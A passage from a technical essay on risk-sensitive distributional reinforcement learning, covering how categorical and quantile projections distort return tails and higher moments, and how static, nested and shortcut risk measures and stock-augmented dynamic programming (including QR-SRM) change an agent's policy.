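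Categorical methods fix a set of evenly spaced values, called atoms, and learn the probability of each. If a return falls between two atoms, the projection splits its probability between them according to how close each one is. With atoms at 2 and 3, a guaranteed return of 2.3 becomes 2 with probability 0.7 and 3 with probability 0.3. The mean is still 2.3, but the variance rises from 0 to 0.21. The projection also moves any return beyond the last atom to that atom, which cuts off the tail of the distribution.

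Quantile methods fix the atoms' probabilities and learn their positions. The projection divides the distribution into N slices of equal probability and puts an atom at the median of each slice, so atom i is at the (2i − 1)/(2N) quantile. With 200 atoms, the lowest is at the 0.25% quantile and the highest at the 99.75% quantile.

### Bellman closedness

*Statistics and Samples in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Rowland et al., 2019) examines which features of the return an agent can learn exactly by recursion. It defines a set of statistics as Bellman closed if, in any environment, their values at one state can be computed from the rewards, the discount factor and the values of the same statistics at the next states. The mean is Bellman closed by itself, and the mean and variance are closed as a pair.

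The median is not closed, meaning that the medians at the next states aren't enough to determine the median one step earlier. Suppose an agent moves with probability 0.4 to a state that always returns 0, and with probability 0.6 to a state whose median return is 1. If the second state always returns 1, the median of the mixture is 1. But if the second state returns −1 with probability 0.4 and 1 otherwise, its median is still 1, while the median of the mixture is 0.

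Rowland and colleagues prove that among statistics of the form E[h(Z)], where Z is the return and h is some function, every finite closed set is equivalent to the moments up to some order. They also show that neither a finite set of quantiles nor the statistics behind the categorical method are closed. Marthe and colleagues report that without discounting, closed sets can also include powers of the return multiplied by an exponential, and hence exponential utility. They know of no closed set that contains CVaR.

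The moment recursion has no projection error, so it can in principle compute the exact skewness and kurtosis of a fixed policy's return. This gives the moment objective an advantage over distortion risk measures, which an agent has to maximise using an approximate distribution.

The approximation fails in different ways for different methods. Rowland and colleagues tested three methods on a short chain of states with a discount factor of 0.9 and a reward at the end that clusters around two values. The categorical method fitted the true distribution well but overstated its variance. Another method learned expectiles, which generalise the mean as quantiles generalise the median. The τ-expectile minimises the average squared error, with weight τ on errors for returns above it and 1 − τ on errors for returns below it. The expectile method fitted the reward distribution at the end of the chain,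 but its estimates collapsed to a single point a few updates further back.

The collapse occurs because the method treats expectiles as if they were possible returns. For a return that is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the expectiles at 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4 are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. If the agent's next update treats these values as three equally likely returns, the variance falls from 0.25 to 0.042. The new distribution's expectiles at the same levels are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, and treating those as returns reduces the variance to 0.007. Two updates have removed 97% of the variance, although the true return distribution has not changed.

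The third method, which Rowland and colleagues proposed, first constructs a set of returns that has the learned expectiles and then passes those returns back. It stayed accurate along the whole chain. Constructing the returns first makes the recursion consistent, but it can't recover features of the tail that the expectiles don't capture.

### One projection of an exponential return

Quantile methods distort tails in their own way, as a single projection shows. An exponential distribution with mean 1 has variance 1, skewness 2 and kurtosis 9. Its quantile at p is −ln(1 − p), so the atoms are easy to calculate. The last row of the table uses this distribution reflected about its mean, which gives it a long left tail.

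| Statistic | True value | 32 atoms | 200 atoms | 1,000 atoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | 1 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Skewness | 2 | 1.53 | 1.84 | 1.95 |
| Kurtosis | 9 | 5.19 | 7.34 | 8.34 |
| L-skewness | 0.333 | 0.318 | 0.331 | 0.333 |
| L-kurtosis | 0.167 | 0.146 | 0.164 | 0.166 |
| CVaR at level 0.1, mirror image | −1.303 | −1.191 | −1.285 | −1.299 |

With 200 atoms, the variance is 2% too low, the skewness 8% and the kurtosis 18%. Almost all of the loss in kurtosis comes from the top atom. The best 0.5% of returns contribute 5.04 to the true fourth central moment of 9. The projection replaces them with one value, 5.99, which contributes only 3.10. Adding atoms helps slowly, because the error in the fourth moment shrinks roughly like (ln N)³/N. Going from 200 atoms to 1,000 reduces the error in kurtosis only from 1.66 to 0.66.

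CVaR at level 0.1 is much less sensitive. With 200 atoms, it averages the worst 20 and is off by 0.017, or 1.3%. The error is larger when CVaR averages fewer atoms. At level 0.01, it averages only two and is off by 0.16. L-skewness and L-kurtosis are also accurate, because the L-moments behind them are linear in the quantiles. A spectrum that puts chosen weights on the L-moments λ₂, λ₃ and λ₄ therefore suits a quantile method better than penalties on ordinary skewness and kurtosis calculated from the same atoms.

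The projection also shifts the mean. The learned mean is about 0.35/N too low for the exponential distribution and too high by the same amount for its mirror image. An agent that maximises its learned mean therefore has a slight, unintended preference for long left tails.

With few atoms, this can change the agent's choice. In an example from Rowland and colleagues, one action leads to an exponential return with mean 1, and the other leads to a mirrored exponential return with mean 0.85 and maximum 1.85. Both the categorical and the quantile method picked the second action. With four quantile atoms, the learned means are 0.92 for the first action and 0.93 for the second, which is the wrong order. With five or more, the order is correct, so a network with 200 atoms would choose correctly for this pair.

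### How projection errors build up

An agent projects after every update, so errors from later steps of an episode feed into its estimates for earlier steps. Marthe and colleagues bound the total error for episodes with a fixed number of steps and no discounting. If the agent knows all the probabilities and uses N quantile atoms, the error in a distortion risk measure or an expected utility is at most

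L·H·Δ/(2N).

H is the number of steps and Δ is the length of an interval that contains every possible return. One projection moves the quantiles by at most Δ/(2N) on average, and the errors from the H projections add up. L is the largest slope of the distortion function g or of the utility function. Multiplying the bound on the distribution's error by L gives a bound on the objective's error.

For a distortion risk measure, L is the maximum of the spectrum φ, which is 1/α for CVaR and 4 for the expected minimum of four draws. The Wang and proportional hazard spectra grow without limit toward the worst quantiles, so the bound doesn't apply to them. For powers of the return, L is the largest slope, which depends on the range. If the return is measured from the middle of an interval of width Δ, L is 3Δ²/4 for the third power and Δ³/2 for the fourth.

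Marthe and colleagues tested the bound on a chain of 70 steps, using 1,000 atoms. Each step gave a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability. The average gap between true and learned quantiles matched the sum of the errors from the separate projections, and the bound was about twice as large. The errors in CVaR at levels 0.1 and 0.25 grew with the square of the number of steps, as the theory predicts, but were well below the bound.

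In the same setting, the bound guarantees little about higher moments. H and Δ are both 70, so H·Δ/(2N) is 2.45. For CVaR at level 0.1, L is 10, so the bound is 24.5 on returns that range from 0 to 70. For the fourth power of the distance from the mean, 35, L is 171,500, so the bound is about 420,000, while the true fourth central moment is 910.

Bounds of this kind are often too loose to be useful. Rowland and colleagues bound the average error across the learned quantiles of discounted returns. With rewards between −1 and 1, a discount factor of 0.99 and 200 atoms, their bound is 302, but the returns lie in a range only 200 wide.

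The worst case can still happen. Suppose an episode lasts up to 100 steps, and each step has a 0.2% chance of a disaster that ends the episode with a return of −100. Otherwise the return is 0. The chance of a disaster during the episode is 18%. At the last step, the return is −100 with probability 0.2% and 0 otherwise. With 200 atoms, the lowest is at the 0.25% quantile, which is 0, so the projection removes the disaster. The same happens one step earlier, because the agent combines a 0.2% chance of disaster with a next state whose learned return is always 0.

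After 100 steps, the learned return is exactly 0. The true mean is −18, an error of 18 against a bound of 25, and the true CVaR at level 0.1 is −100. A distortion risk measure or moment penalty computed from the learned distribution cannot make the agent avoid this risk, because that distribution puts all its probability on 0.

More atoms don't fix this reliably. With 300 atoms, the lowest is at the 0.17% quantile, so it falls on the disaster, but each atom has a probability of 0.33%, more than the true 0.2%. With 50 steps to go, the learned chance of disaster is 17%, compared with a true chance of 9.5%. A categorical method with atoms at −100 and 0 would get this example exactly right, as would the moment recursion.

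Categorical methods build up the opposite error. If the atoms are a distance h apart and returns fall evenly across the gaps, each projection adds h²/6 to the variance on average. Over many updates, the extra variance approaches

h² / (6(1 − γ²)).

*Quantile Geometry Regularization for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical setup for Atari games, with 51 atoms between −10 and 10. The spacing h is then 0.4, and with γ = 0.99 the extra variance is about 1.3. If the true return has variance 1, skewness 2 and kurtosis 9, and the added spread is independent of it, the learned skewness is about 0.56 and the learned kurtosis about 4.1. The third central moment hardly changes, but dividing it by the cube of a larger standard deviation makes the return look much more symmetric. Kuang and colleagues observe that practitioners usually choose a wide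 range for the atoms. This increases h unless they also add atoms, while a narrow range cuts off the tails.

### Sampling error in the tails

So far, the agent has known all the probabilities. When it has to estimate them from data, the outermost quantiles are the hardest to learn. Where returns are rare, the cumulative probability curve is nearly flat, so a small error in cumulative probability causes a large error in the quantile. For large samples, the quantile error is approximately the error in cumulative probability divided by the density at that quantile (*Online Inference in Distributional Temporal-Difference Learning*, 2026). For n independent draws from the exponential distribution, the standard error is about 1/√n for the median and 20/√n for the 99.75% quantile.

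Quantile temporal-difference learning, a standard way to learn quantiles from individual transitions, moves an atom at level τ by

step size × (τ − share of target atoms below it).

The lowest of 200 atoms has τ = 0.0025. It rises by 0.0025 of a step when no target atom is below it, and falls by 0.9975 of a step when all of them are. It therefore takes 399 transitions of the first kind to undo one of the second. *A Finite-Sample Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that this slow correction is partly offset by smaller random fluctuations. With a well-chosen step size, the error in the worst atom is of order √(m/T), up to logarithmic factors, for m atoms and T rounds of updates. Keeping the same guarantee with four times as many atoms takes about four times as many rounds, so adding atoms to reduce projection error can make the extremes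 slower to learn.

The number of atoms matters less for statistics that average over many quantiles. *Near Minimax Rates for Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng and Zhang, 2026) studies an agent that estimates the rewards and transitions from n samples of each state and action, then calculates m quantiles, one per atom. The paper measures error by the Wasserstein distance of order p, which averages the pth powers of the gaps between matching quantiles and takes the pth root. For p up to 2, the error shrinks like 1/√n regardless of the number of atoms. For higher p, the guarantee worsens by a factor of m^(1/2 − 1/p) if the reward densities fall to zero at the ends of their range, and the paper constructs an environment where this growth is unavoidable, up to logarithmic factors. If the densities stay above some positive level, the number of atoms doesn't matter for any p.

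By the same argument as in Marthe and colleagues' bound, the average gap (p = 1) bounds the errors in CVaR at a fixed level and in the moments of a bounded return. Their sampling errors therefore don't grow with the number of atoms, although the constant for the fourth moment can still be as large as Δ³/2. The factor is largest for the single worst atom, where it is √m, or about 14 for 200 atoms. This is a problem for mixtures of the mean and the minimum, the only distortion risk measures that guarantee prudence, because a quantile agent would have to estimate the minimum from that one atom.

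*Statistical Efficiency and Inference of Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Peng and Zhang, 2026) provides confidence intervals for learned quantiles and for the average of any smooth function of the return, including its third and fourth powers. In an environment with two states, 95% intervals for one such function contained the correct value 83% to 86% of the time with 10 samples per state, and 93% to 97% of the time with 100 or more.

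The "correct value" here is the one that the projected distribution would have with unlimited data. For an exponential return and 200 atoms, an interval for kurtosis built this way would converge to 7.3 instead of the true value of 9. The paper bounds the remaining gap separately, showing that each quantile is off by at most 1/(1 − γ) times the largest change in the quantile function over a probability step of 1/(2m). This bound goes to zero as m grows if the quantile function is continuous, which the paper ensures by assuming that rewards have a continuous, positive density. A return with a rare disaster violates that assumption because its quantile function jumps.

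*Online Inference for Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, by Cheng and Zhang (2026), extends the intervals to agents that learn as data arrive. One experiment uses a model of blood glucose control with 15 states and ten quantile atoms. The target is the 5% quantile of the return after severe hypoglycaemia, a state the policy visits only 0.55% of the time. For returns between 0 and 10, the average 95% interval was 0.007 wide when every state supplied a sample in each of 500,000 rounds, but 1.13 wide when the data came from one continuous trajectory. An older method gave narrower intervals on the same trajectory, but they contained the target only 24% of the time.

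The paper also estimates CVaR at level 0.1 from 175,392 records of Belgian electricity prices. For one of its seven states, the narrower of two intervals runs from 5.31 to 5.40. With 20 atoms, this CVaR is the average of the lowest two. For a return with an exponential left tail and a standard deviation of 1, that average overstates the mean of the worst tenth of returns by 0.16, and the interval does not account for this error.

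### Errors from fitting a network

Deep reinforcement learning agents use a neural network to predict the quantiles, and usually don't train it on the exact quantile loss. Rowland and colleagues note that practical versions often use a Huber loss, which is quadratic for errors below a threshold and linear for larger ones. If the threshold is 1 and all returns are within 1 of each other, this is the expectile loss, up to a constant factor. The agent then learns expectiles but passes them back as if they were returns, the mistake that made the spread collapse in the chain experiment. Multiplying all rewards by 100 would largely avoid the problem, so the learned skewness and kurtosis can depend on the unit of reward even though the true values don't.

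In a test on a chain of 15 states, Rowland and colleagues considerably reduced the error in these Huber quantiles by constructing a consistent set of returns before each update. This requires extra computation because each construction involves solving an optimisation problem.

Network errors are also largest in the tails. Kuang and colleagues attribute this to the scarcity of extreme returns in the data. They discuss a 2020 method by Kuznetsov and colleagues that discards the highest atoms to stabilize learning, and object that it loses potentially useful information. Discarding these atoms also changes the objective. Averaging the lowest 90% of atoms gives CVaR at level 0.9, which puts a weight of −0.4 on λ₃, so the agent becomes averse to positive skewness even if the designer only wanted a more stable estimate of the mean.

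Kuang and colleagues propose a different estimate of the mean, based on the Cornish–Fisher expansion, which approximates quantiles from the mean, standard deviation, skewness and kurtosis. They use the expansion to reduce the variance of the estimated mean, so improved scores from their agent are not evidence that it estimates skewness or kurtosis well.

Zhang and colleagues try to prevent the collapse directly. They found that the implicit quantile network, the Atari agent by Dabney and colleagues, lost much of the true spread on a chain of only four states. They therefore add a correction to the training target at each quantile level τ. The simplest correction is ε(2τ − 1), which lowers the low quantiles, raises the high ones and leaves the mean unchanged. The size ε shrinks towards zero during training.

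They tested a variant of this correction on a simulated boat that has to avoid obstacles in unpredictable currents. When both agents became more risk averse near obstacles, the corrected agent reached its goal in 86% of episodes and the original in 71%. This was mostly because the corrected agent ran out of time in only 0.2% of episodes, compared with 13.5% for the original. Their collision rates were 14.2% and 15.4%, a difference well within the variation between training runs. The results suggest that the correction makes training more stable, but they provide little evidence about the accuracy of the learned tails.

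The correction can't restore lost asymmetry because it changes the quantiles at τ and 1 − τ by equal and opposite amounts, which cancel in λ₃, where the two quantiles have equal weight. The simple form also leaves λ₄ unchanged and adds ε/3 to λ₂. Applied once to an exponential return with ε = 1, it raises λ₂ from 0.50 to 0.83, which lowers L-skewness from 0.33 to 0.20 and L-kurtosis from 0.17 to 0.10.

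## How the timing of the risk measure changes the policy

Even an agent that knows every return distribution exactly must choose when to apply its risk measure. It can apply the measure once, to the return of the whole episode, or at every step. The most common method in deep reinforcement learning falls between these two. The timing matters for third- and fourth-order risk because the same measure can make the agent choose the left-skewed lottery A under one procedure and the prudent lottery B under another.

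### Static, nested and per-step measures

A static measure ranks policies by ρ(G), where G is the return of the whole episode.

A nested measure works backwards from the end. At each state it replaces the uncertain future with a single number, the measure of what follows, and then applies the measure again one step earlier:

ρ(R₀ + γρ(R₁ + γρ(R₂ + …))).

Each inner ρ uses the probabilities that hold once the agent has reached the state in question.

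The third procedure is a shortcut that Dabney and colleagues used in their implicit quantile network. The agent learns the distribution of the future return for each state and action, and at each state picks the action whose distribution has the best distorted mean. The training target is the reward plus γ times the undistorted quantiles at the next state, for the action the same rule picks there. The learned distributions therefore describe the policy's actual returns, and the distortion affects only the choice of action. Moghimi and Ku list several later algorithms that adopted the shortcut because it is simple.

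The shortcut passes a whole distribution back to the previous step, so it isn't a nested measure, which would pass back a single number. It isn't a static measure either, because the choice of action late in an episode doesn't depend on the rewards the agent has already collected or the other ways the episode could have gone.

### The test pairs in two stages

Suppose lotteries A and B play out in two stages, without discounting. The agent chooses a lottery, learns whether its starting amount is 2 or 3, and then learns the outcome of the added risk, which subtracts 2 with probability 1/3 and adds 1 with probability 2/3. The risk measure is CVaR at level 1/2.

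The static measure does not depend on the stages. It is 2 for A and 5/3 for B, so the agent takes A, as it does in a single stage.

The nested measure starts with the second stage. In A, the risk applies to the starting amount of 2 and turns it into 0 or 3, and the worst half of that gamble averages 1. The two states are therefore worth 1 and 3, and A is worth 1, the value of the worse half. In B, the risk applies to 3 and turns it into 1 or 4, and the worst half of that gamble averages 2. The other state is also worth 2, so B is worth 2 and the agent chooses B.

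This result holds for every risk-averse spectral measure except the mean, not only for CVaR. Under such a measure, adding a zero-mean risk to a sure amount lowers its value by a premium p that doesn't depend on the amount. If two equally likely states are worth x and x − k, bearing the risk in the bad state changes their values to x and x − k − p. Bearing it in the good state changes them to x − p and x − k. Both pairs have the same average, but the second pair is closer together, so the measure ranks it higher.

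A nested spectral measure thus leads to the prudent choice for every loss and every zero-mean risk if the agent learns the state first. Among static distortion measures, only mixtures of the mean and the minimum guarantee this. The nested agent does not need dual prudence, because its aversion to spread at each stage is enough.

In pair C/D, the static measure is −1 for C and −0.5 for D, so the agent chooses D, the intemperate option. For the nested measure, suppose the agent first learns which state it is in and then sees all the coin flips in that state at once. Both states in C are worth −1, so C is worth −1. In D, the state without flips is worth 0, and the state with two flips is worth −1 because the worst half of its outcomes is split equally between −2 and 0. D takes the value of its worse state, −1, so the agent is indifferent between C and D.

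Nested CVaR ranks C higher at every level below 1 except 1/2. But temperance isn't guaranteed with other spectral measures. With half the weight on the mean and half on CVaR at level 1/2, C is worth −0.5 and D is worth −0.375, so the agent chooses D. If the two flips in D happen one after the other, the state that contains them loses exactly twice the premium of one flip. The argument for prudence then applies here too, and the agent chooses C under every risk-averse spectral measure except the mean.

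The value of a nested measure therefore depends on when the agent learns things as well as on its final outcome. This can make the measure extremely conservative. For 100 successive fair coin flips, each worth +1 or −1, the static CVaR of the total at level 1/2 is −7.96. The nested CVaR is −100, the worst possible total, even though its probability is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰. Moghimi and Ku give this kind of conservatism and the difficulty of choosing a sensible level as reasons to prefer a static measure.

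### Why the shortcut optimises neither objective

When the agent makes only one decision, at the start, the shortcut gives the same ranking as the static measure, so the agent takes A in the two-stage example. The shortcut differs from the static measure when the agent has later decisions to make. Suppose a third option, W, pays 10 with probability 1/2. Otherwise, the agent chooses between a sure 1 and a coin flip for 0 or 5.

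| Procedure (CVaR at level 1/2) | A | B | W | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 2 | 1.67 | 2.5, with the coin flip | W |
| Nested | 1 | 2 | 1, with the sure 1 | B |
| Shortcut | 2 | 1.67 | 1, with the sure 1 | A |

The three procedures lead to three different choices. The worst half of W's returns is the cases where the 10 doesn't come. These average 2.5 if the agent then flips the coin and 1 if it doesn't, so the best static plan includes the flip. Under the shortcut, the agent considers only the worst half of what is still to come, which is 0 for the flip. It therefore expects to take the sure 1, which makes it undervalue W from the start.

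The static plan is time-inconsistent, like the best plan under the moment objective J. Once the 10 does not come, an agent that recalculates CVaR prefers the sure 1, so it has to stick to a plan it would no longer choose. Coache and Jaimungal (2025), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Distortion Risk Measures*, call this a precommitment strategy. They define a measure as time-consistent if, whenever two streams of rewards are identical up to some date and the measure ranks the first at least as high from then on, it also ranks the first at least as high now. As they recount, Andrzej Ruszczyński proved in 2010 that, under mild conditions, a measure is time-consistent exactly when it has the nested form.

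Few risk measures are both static and nested. Moghimi and Ku cite a 2009 result by Kupper and Schachermayer which implies that, in a broad class of risk-averse measures, only the certainty equivalent of exponential utility is both, including its limiting cases, the mean and the worst possible return. All three procedures give the same result for that objective when there is no discounting.

The shortcut can lead to a much worse policy. *Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which an agent chooses twice between a sure −5 and a gamble that pays 100 with probability 0.9 and −10 otherwise. The objective is CVaR at level 0.1. At the second choice, the gamble has a CVaR of −10, so the shortcut picks the sure −5. At the first choice, the gamble followed by a sure −5 has a CVaR of −15, so the shortcut picks the sure −5 again,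 for a total return of −10.

Taking both gambles would give a CVaR of 79, because the worst tenth of outcomes consists of a 1% chance of −20 and a 9% chance of 90. (The paper prints 7.9, which leaves out the division by 0.1.) A nested agent would also take the two sure losses. Zhou and colleagues prove that repeating the shortcut's update is guaranteed to reach the best static value only if the measure is the mean or a linear function of it.

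### What dynamic programming can optimise

Dynamic programming finds a policy by working backwards from the last step, choosing the best action at each state given the choices already made for later states. Marthe and colleagues ask which objectives this procedure always optimises if the agent keeps the exact return distribution at every state, which is the shortcut without estimation error. They prove that an objective has to meet two conditions for the procedure to always optimise it.

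The first is independence, which requires that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery not reverse their ranking. CVaR at level 1/2 violates this requirement. It ranks a sure 1 above a coin flip for 0 or 5, but reverses the ranking when each is mixed half and half with a sure 10. This reversal is the problem in option W.

The second condition is that adding the same amount to every outcome must not reverse a ranking, since the agent doesn't keep track of what it has collected. Square-root utility violates this condition because it ranks a sure 1 above a coin flip between 0 and 3, but ranks the flip higher if the agent has already collected 10.

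Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that any continuous objective that satisfies independence ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function. Marthe and colleagues prove that only linear and exponential utilities also meet the second condition. In finite episodes without discounting, these are therefore the only continuous objectives that dynamic programming can optimise exactly without extra state. Learning whole distributions doesn't add any others, although it may make training more stable. A designer who wants a prudent and temperate agent under these conditions has to use exponential utility and accept the fixed weights it puts on the cumulants.

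Discounting removes exponential utility from the list too, because multiplying all returns by γ can change how it ranks them. Marthe and colleagues point to a 1987 method by Chung and Sobel that changes the utility function at each step. A return that begins t steps into the episode is weighted by γᵗ, so the agent's risk aversion must shrink from k to kγᵗ. The resulting policy depends on the time as well as the state.

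### Adding the stock

Giving the agent a memory of its past rewards removes many of these limits. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, add a number called the stock to the state, an idea they credit to a 2011 paper by Bäuerle and Ott. Without discounting, the stock is an initial value plus all the rewards so far. With discounting, it changes after each reward r from c to

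(c + r)/γ.

The division keeps past and future rewards in the same units. At any time t, the sum of the stock and the remaining return equals the sum of the initial stock and the whole return, divided by γᵗ. An agent that controls the distribution of the first sum therefore controls the distribution of its whole return.

Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that in finite episodes, dynamic programming on the state and the stock works if and only if the objective meets two conditions. First, if one set of return distributions is at least as good as another from every starting point, it must also be at least as good when the starting point is random. Second, multiplying all returns by γ must not reverse a ranking. For infinite episodes, they also assume a limit on how quickly the objective can change with the return distribution, but they don't know whether this limit is necessary.

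Every expected utility meets the first condition, and the second holds trivially without discounting. In finite, undiscounted episodes, an agent with a stock can therefore maximise any expected utility, including every prudent and temperate one. It doesn't need a special algorithm if the designer replaces each reward r with the increase it causes in the utility of the stock c, u(c + r) − u(c). These increases add up to the utility of the final stock minus a constant, so ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the expected utility.

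Discounting restricts the choice of u, which has to satisfy

u(γx) = αu(x) + (1 − α)u(0)

for some fixed α. A pure square satisfies this with α = γ² and a pure cube with α = γ³, but a sum of the two doesn't, and neither does an exponential. Ávila Pires and colleagues suggest that the restriction may disappear if the agent tracks its discounted rewards and the accumulated discount factor as two separate numbers.

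Even with a stock, CVaR doesn't work as a rule for ranking actions. In option W, the stock is 0 after the 10 fails to come, so CVaR still ranks the sure 1 above the coin flip. Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that any objective that meets the first condition and the limit on its rate of change is an expected utility, which CVaR is not.

CVaR has to be reached indirectly, through the formula

CVaR(G) = max over b of { b + (1/α) E min(G − b, 0) }.

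For a fixed b, this is an expected utility that penalises shortfalls below b, and the agent can maximise it by starting with a stock of −b. In option W with b = 5, if the agent does not receive the 10, the average shortfall is 2.5 for the coin flip and 4 for the sure 1. The agent therefore flips the coin, as the static plan requires. The designer then repeats the calculation for a grid of b values. Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that a fine enough grid comes as close as desired to the best CVaR.

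One way to control the shape of the return is to choose a target distribution with the desired skewness and kurtosis, then penalise the average gap between its quantiles and the policy's. The theorem also implies that dynamic programming can't optimise this objective unless the target is a single value. If the target is a fair coin flip between 0 and 1, for example, a certain return of 0 and a certain return of 1 are equally far from it, but an equal mixture of the two matches it exactly. The best action in one state therefore depends on what the agent does in others.

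Dynamic programming can maximise a few objectives that aren't expected utilities. One example, in finite, undiscounted episodes, is an objective that equals 1 if the return is certain not to be negative and 0 otherwise. It is an open question whether dynamic programming can maximise any objective other than an expected utility in infinite, discounted episodes.

### Moments about a fixed number

The moment objective J, with its weights a, b and c, is close to an expected utility. If m is a fixed number, the average of

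f(x) = x − a(x − m)² + b(x − m)³ − c(x − m)⁴

is an expected utility, and an agent with a stock can maximise it in finite, undiscounted episodes. But it equals J only if m is the mean return of the policy, which the designer doesn't know before finding the policy.

If the objective uses only the mean and variance, the designer can search over m, as with b in the CVaR formula. The average of (G − m)² is smallest when m is the mean, so maximising over m and the policy together gives the right answer. This doesn't work for the third moment, because the average of (G − m)³ falls as m rises, at a rate of 3E(G − m)², which isn't zero at the mean. A search over m would therefore give the wrong value.

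Another method is to guess m, find the best policy for that m, replace m with the policy's mean, and repeat until m stops changing. This can lead to a policy that doesn't maximise J. In the earlier example of time inconsistency, the agent chooses between 1 and 0 after failing to draw 11. With the weights used there, f rises with x for every m, so the agent always chooses 1 and the search ends at m = 2. The plan of choosing 0 has a higher J even though it is dominated, but no fixed m makes the agent choose 0.

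To maximise J itself, the designer has to find the best policy for each possible mean m and then compare those policies. Finding each one requires adding the term ν(x − m) to f and adjusting ν until the policy's mean equals m. In the example, the agent chooses 0 when m = 1.1 and ν is below −1.25.

Failing to maximise J is an advantage here, because the agent avoids the dominated plan. A designer may therefore prefer to fix m at a target return. The second, third and fourth terms are then no longer central moments, but the problem becomes an ordinary expected-utility problem. The agent is prudent at every return x where b ≥ 4c(x − m).

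### The QR-SRM algorithm

Moghimi and Ku extend the indirect route from CVaR to every spectral measure with a bounded spectrum. Their algorithm, QR-SRM, uses the fact that such a measure can be written as

ρ(G) = max over concave h of { E h(G) + a term that depends only on h and φ }.

For a fixed h, the agent's task is to maximise an expected utility. For a fixed policy, the best h is the local utility described earlier, which has a closed form. The algorithm alternates between the two:

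1. It adds two numbers to the state: s, the discounted rewards so far, and c, the accumulated discount factor. They start at 0 and 1, and after a reward r they become s + cr and γc. If the return still to come is G, the whole return is s + cG.
2. It computes h from the current estimate of the return distribution at the start of the episode. With N quantiles, h is a concave line made of straight pieces. It bends at each quantile, by as much as φ drops over that quantile's share of probability.
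3. It holds h fixed and learns a policy, together with its return distributions, by choosing the action with the highest average of h(s + cG). Otherwise, the updates are those of an ordinary quantile method.
4. It reads off the new distribution at the start of the episode, recomputes h and repeats.

The agent can use the same h at every step because s and c convert any future return into a return for the whole episode. During step 3 the agent is an ordinary expected-utility maximiser, so its attitudes to risk stay fixed until h changes.

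The convergence theorem covers the two parts separately. For a fixed h, the policy after k updates is within

φ(0) γᵏ⁺¹ G_max

of the best one, where G_max is the highest possible return. For CVaR at level 0.1, with γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, it takes 916 updates to bring this bound below 0.1. Across the repetitions, the value of the objective for the current policy and h never falls. Since it can't exceed ρ for the current policy, it provides a lower bound on how good that policy is.

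The theorem doesn't guarantee that the algorithm finds the best policy. Suppose the current policy returns 1 for certain, and another returns 10 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise. The CVaR at level 1/2 is 1 for the first and 8 for the second. The h computed from the certain return is flat above 1 and has slope 2 below it. Its average is 1 for the current policy but only 0.8 for the better one, so the algorithm never switches. If its initial estimate had a median of 10, the algorithm would pick the better policy immediately.

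Adding some weight on the mean to the objective doesn't necessarily help. In the closed form that Moghimi and Ku use, h is always flat above the current policy's highest return, whatever the spectrum, so exceeding that return doesn't increase h. Letting h continue upwards with a slope of φ(1) would be equally valid mathematically. In this example, the algorithm would then switch if the weight on the mean were more than about 2.4%.

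For CVaR, an exhaustive search over b avoids such traps. Moghimi and Ku explain that doing the same for a general spectral measure would require the state to include every quantile that defines h, which they consider impractical.

They also show how to describe a finished policy from the point of view of a later state. An agent that maximises CVaR at level α at the start behaves at a later state as if it were maximising CVaR of the remaining return at a different level,

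F((q − s)/c),

where q is the α-quantile of the whole return at the start, and F gives the cumulative probabilities of the return still to come. In option W, q is 5 and the level rises to 1 once the 10 fails to come, so the agent becomes risk neutral and flips the coin. After good luck, the level falls and the agent becomes more cautious.

In one of their simulated trading episodes, the level starts at 0.5 and moves between 0.08 and 0.82 over the next nine steps. These shifts change the agent's attitude to asymmetry as well as its caution. The weight on λ₃, the L-moment that measures asymmetry, starts at zero. At the second step, the level is 0.17 and the weight is +2.8, so the agent favours positive skewness in its remaining return. Seven steps later, the level is 0.82 and the weight is −0.6, so the agent avoids it. A static objective that is neutral towards skewness can therefore produce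 a policy that seeks positive skewness in some states and avoids it in others.

Moghimi and Ku use these levels only to interpret a policy. They cite a 2023 proof by Hau and colleagues that choosing actions by such a decomposition doesn't reliably find the best policy, contrary to some earlier work on CVaR.

### Actor-critic and nested methods

QR-SRM compares all available actions at each step, so it needs a small, discrete set of them. In their second 2025 paper, Moghimi and Ku replace this comparison with an actor, a separate network that outputs the action, which allows continuous actions such as steering angles or trade sizes. They keep the enlarged state and the update of h. In one version, the actor outputs a single action instead of a probability distribution over actions. Its training step weights the action's effect on each possible remaining return G by φ, evaluated at the rank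 of s + cG in the distribution of whole returns. An outcome therefore gets a high weight only if it would make the whole episode one of the worst, and a low remaining return is not enough. Other versions learn from a fixed dataset and add a penalty or constraint that keeps the policy close to the behaviour in the data.

The guarantees are similar to those for QR-SRM. With finitely many states, actions and rewards, and with h fixed, the policy converges to the best policy the actor can represent. When the algorithm also updates h, the objective never decreases between rounds, but the limit may be only a local optimum.

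Coache and Jaimungal develop an actor-critic method for nested distortion measures. At each step, their agent guards against model error by considering the worst distribution within a distance ε of its estimate, where the distance is the root mean square gap between quantiles. In one version, the worst case must have the same mean and variance as the estimate, so it can differ only in shape, including skewness and kurtosis.

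The size of ε then determines how much the estimated shape matters. If ε is at least √2 times the standard deviation σ, the set includes the least favourable shape for the given φ, and the one-step measure becomes

μ − σ √(∫₀¹ φ(p)² dp − 1),

whatever the skewness or kurtosis of the estimate. For CVaR at level 0.1, this is the mean minus three standard deviations. The agent then ignores skewness within a single step, but it can still be prudent across steps. In the two-stage version of pair A/B, this measure with CVaR at level 1/2 is worth 0.59 for A and 1.59 for B, so the agent again takes B.

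## Training on sampled returns

Dynamic programming can't maximise most of these objectives directly. Policy gradient methods avoid it. The policy is a network that gives each action a probability, and the agent plays a batch of episodes with it. For each episode, the agent computes the log-probability gradient, which is the direction in which to change the network's parameters to make that episode's actions more likely. It then moves the parameters along a weighted average of these directions. In the basic version, called REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams introduced in 1992, the weight is the return G:

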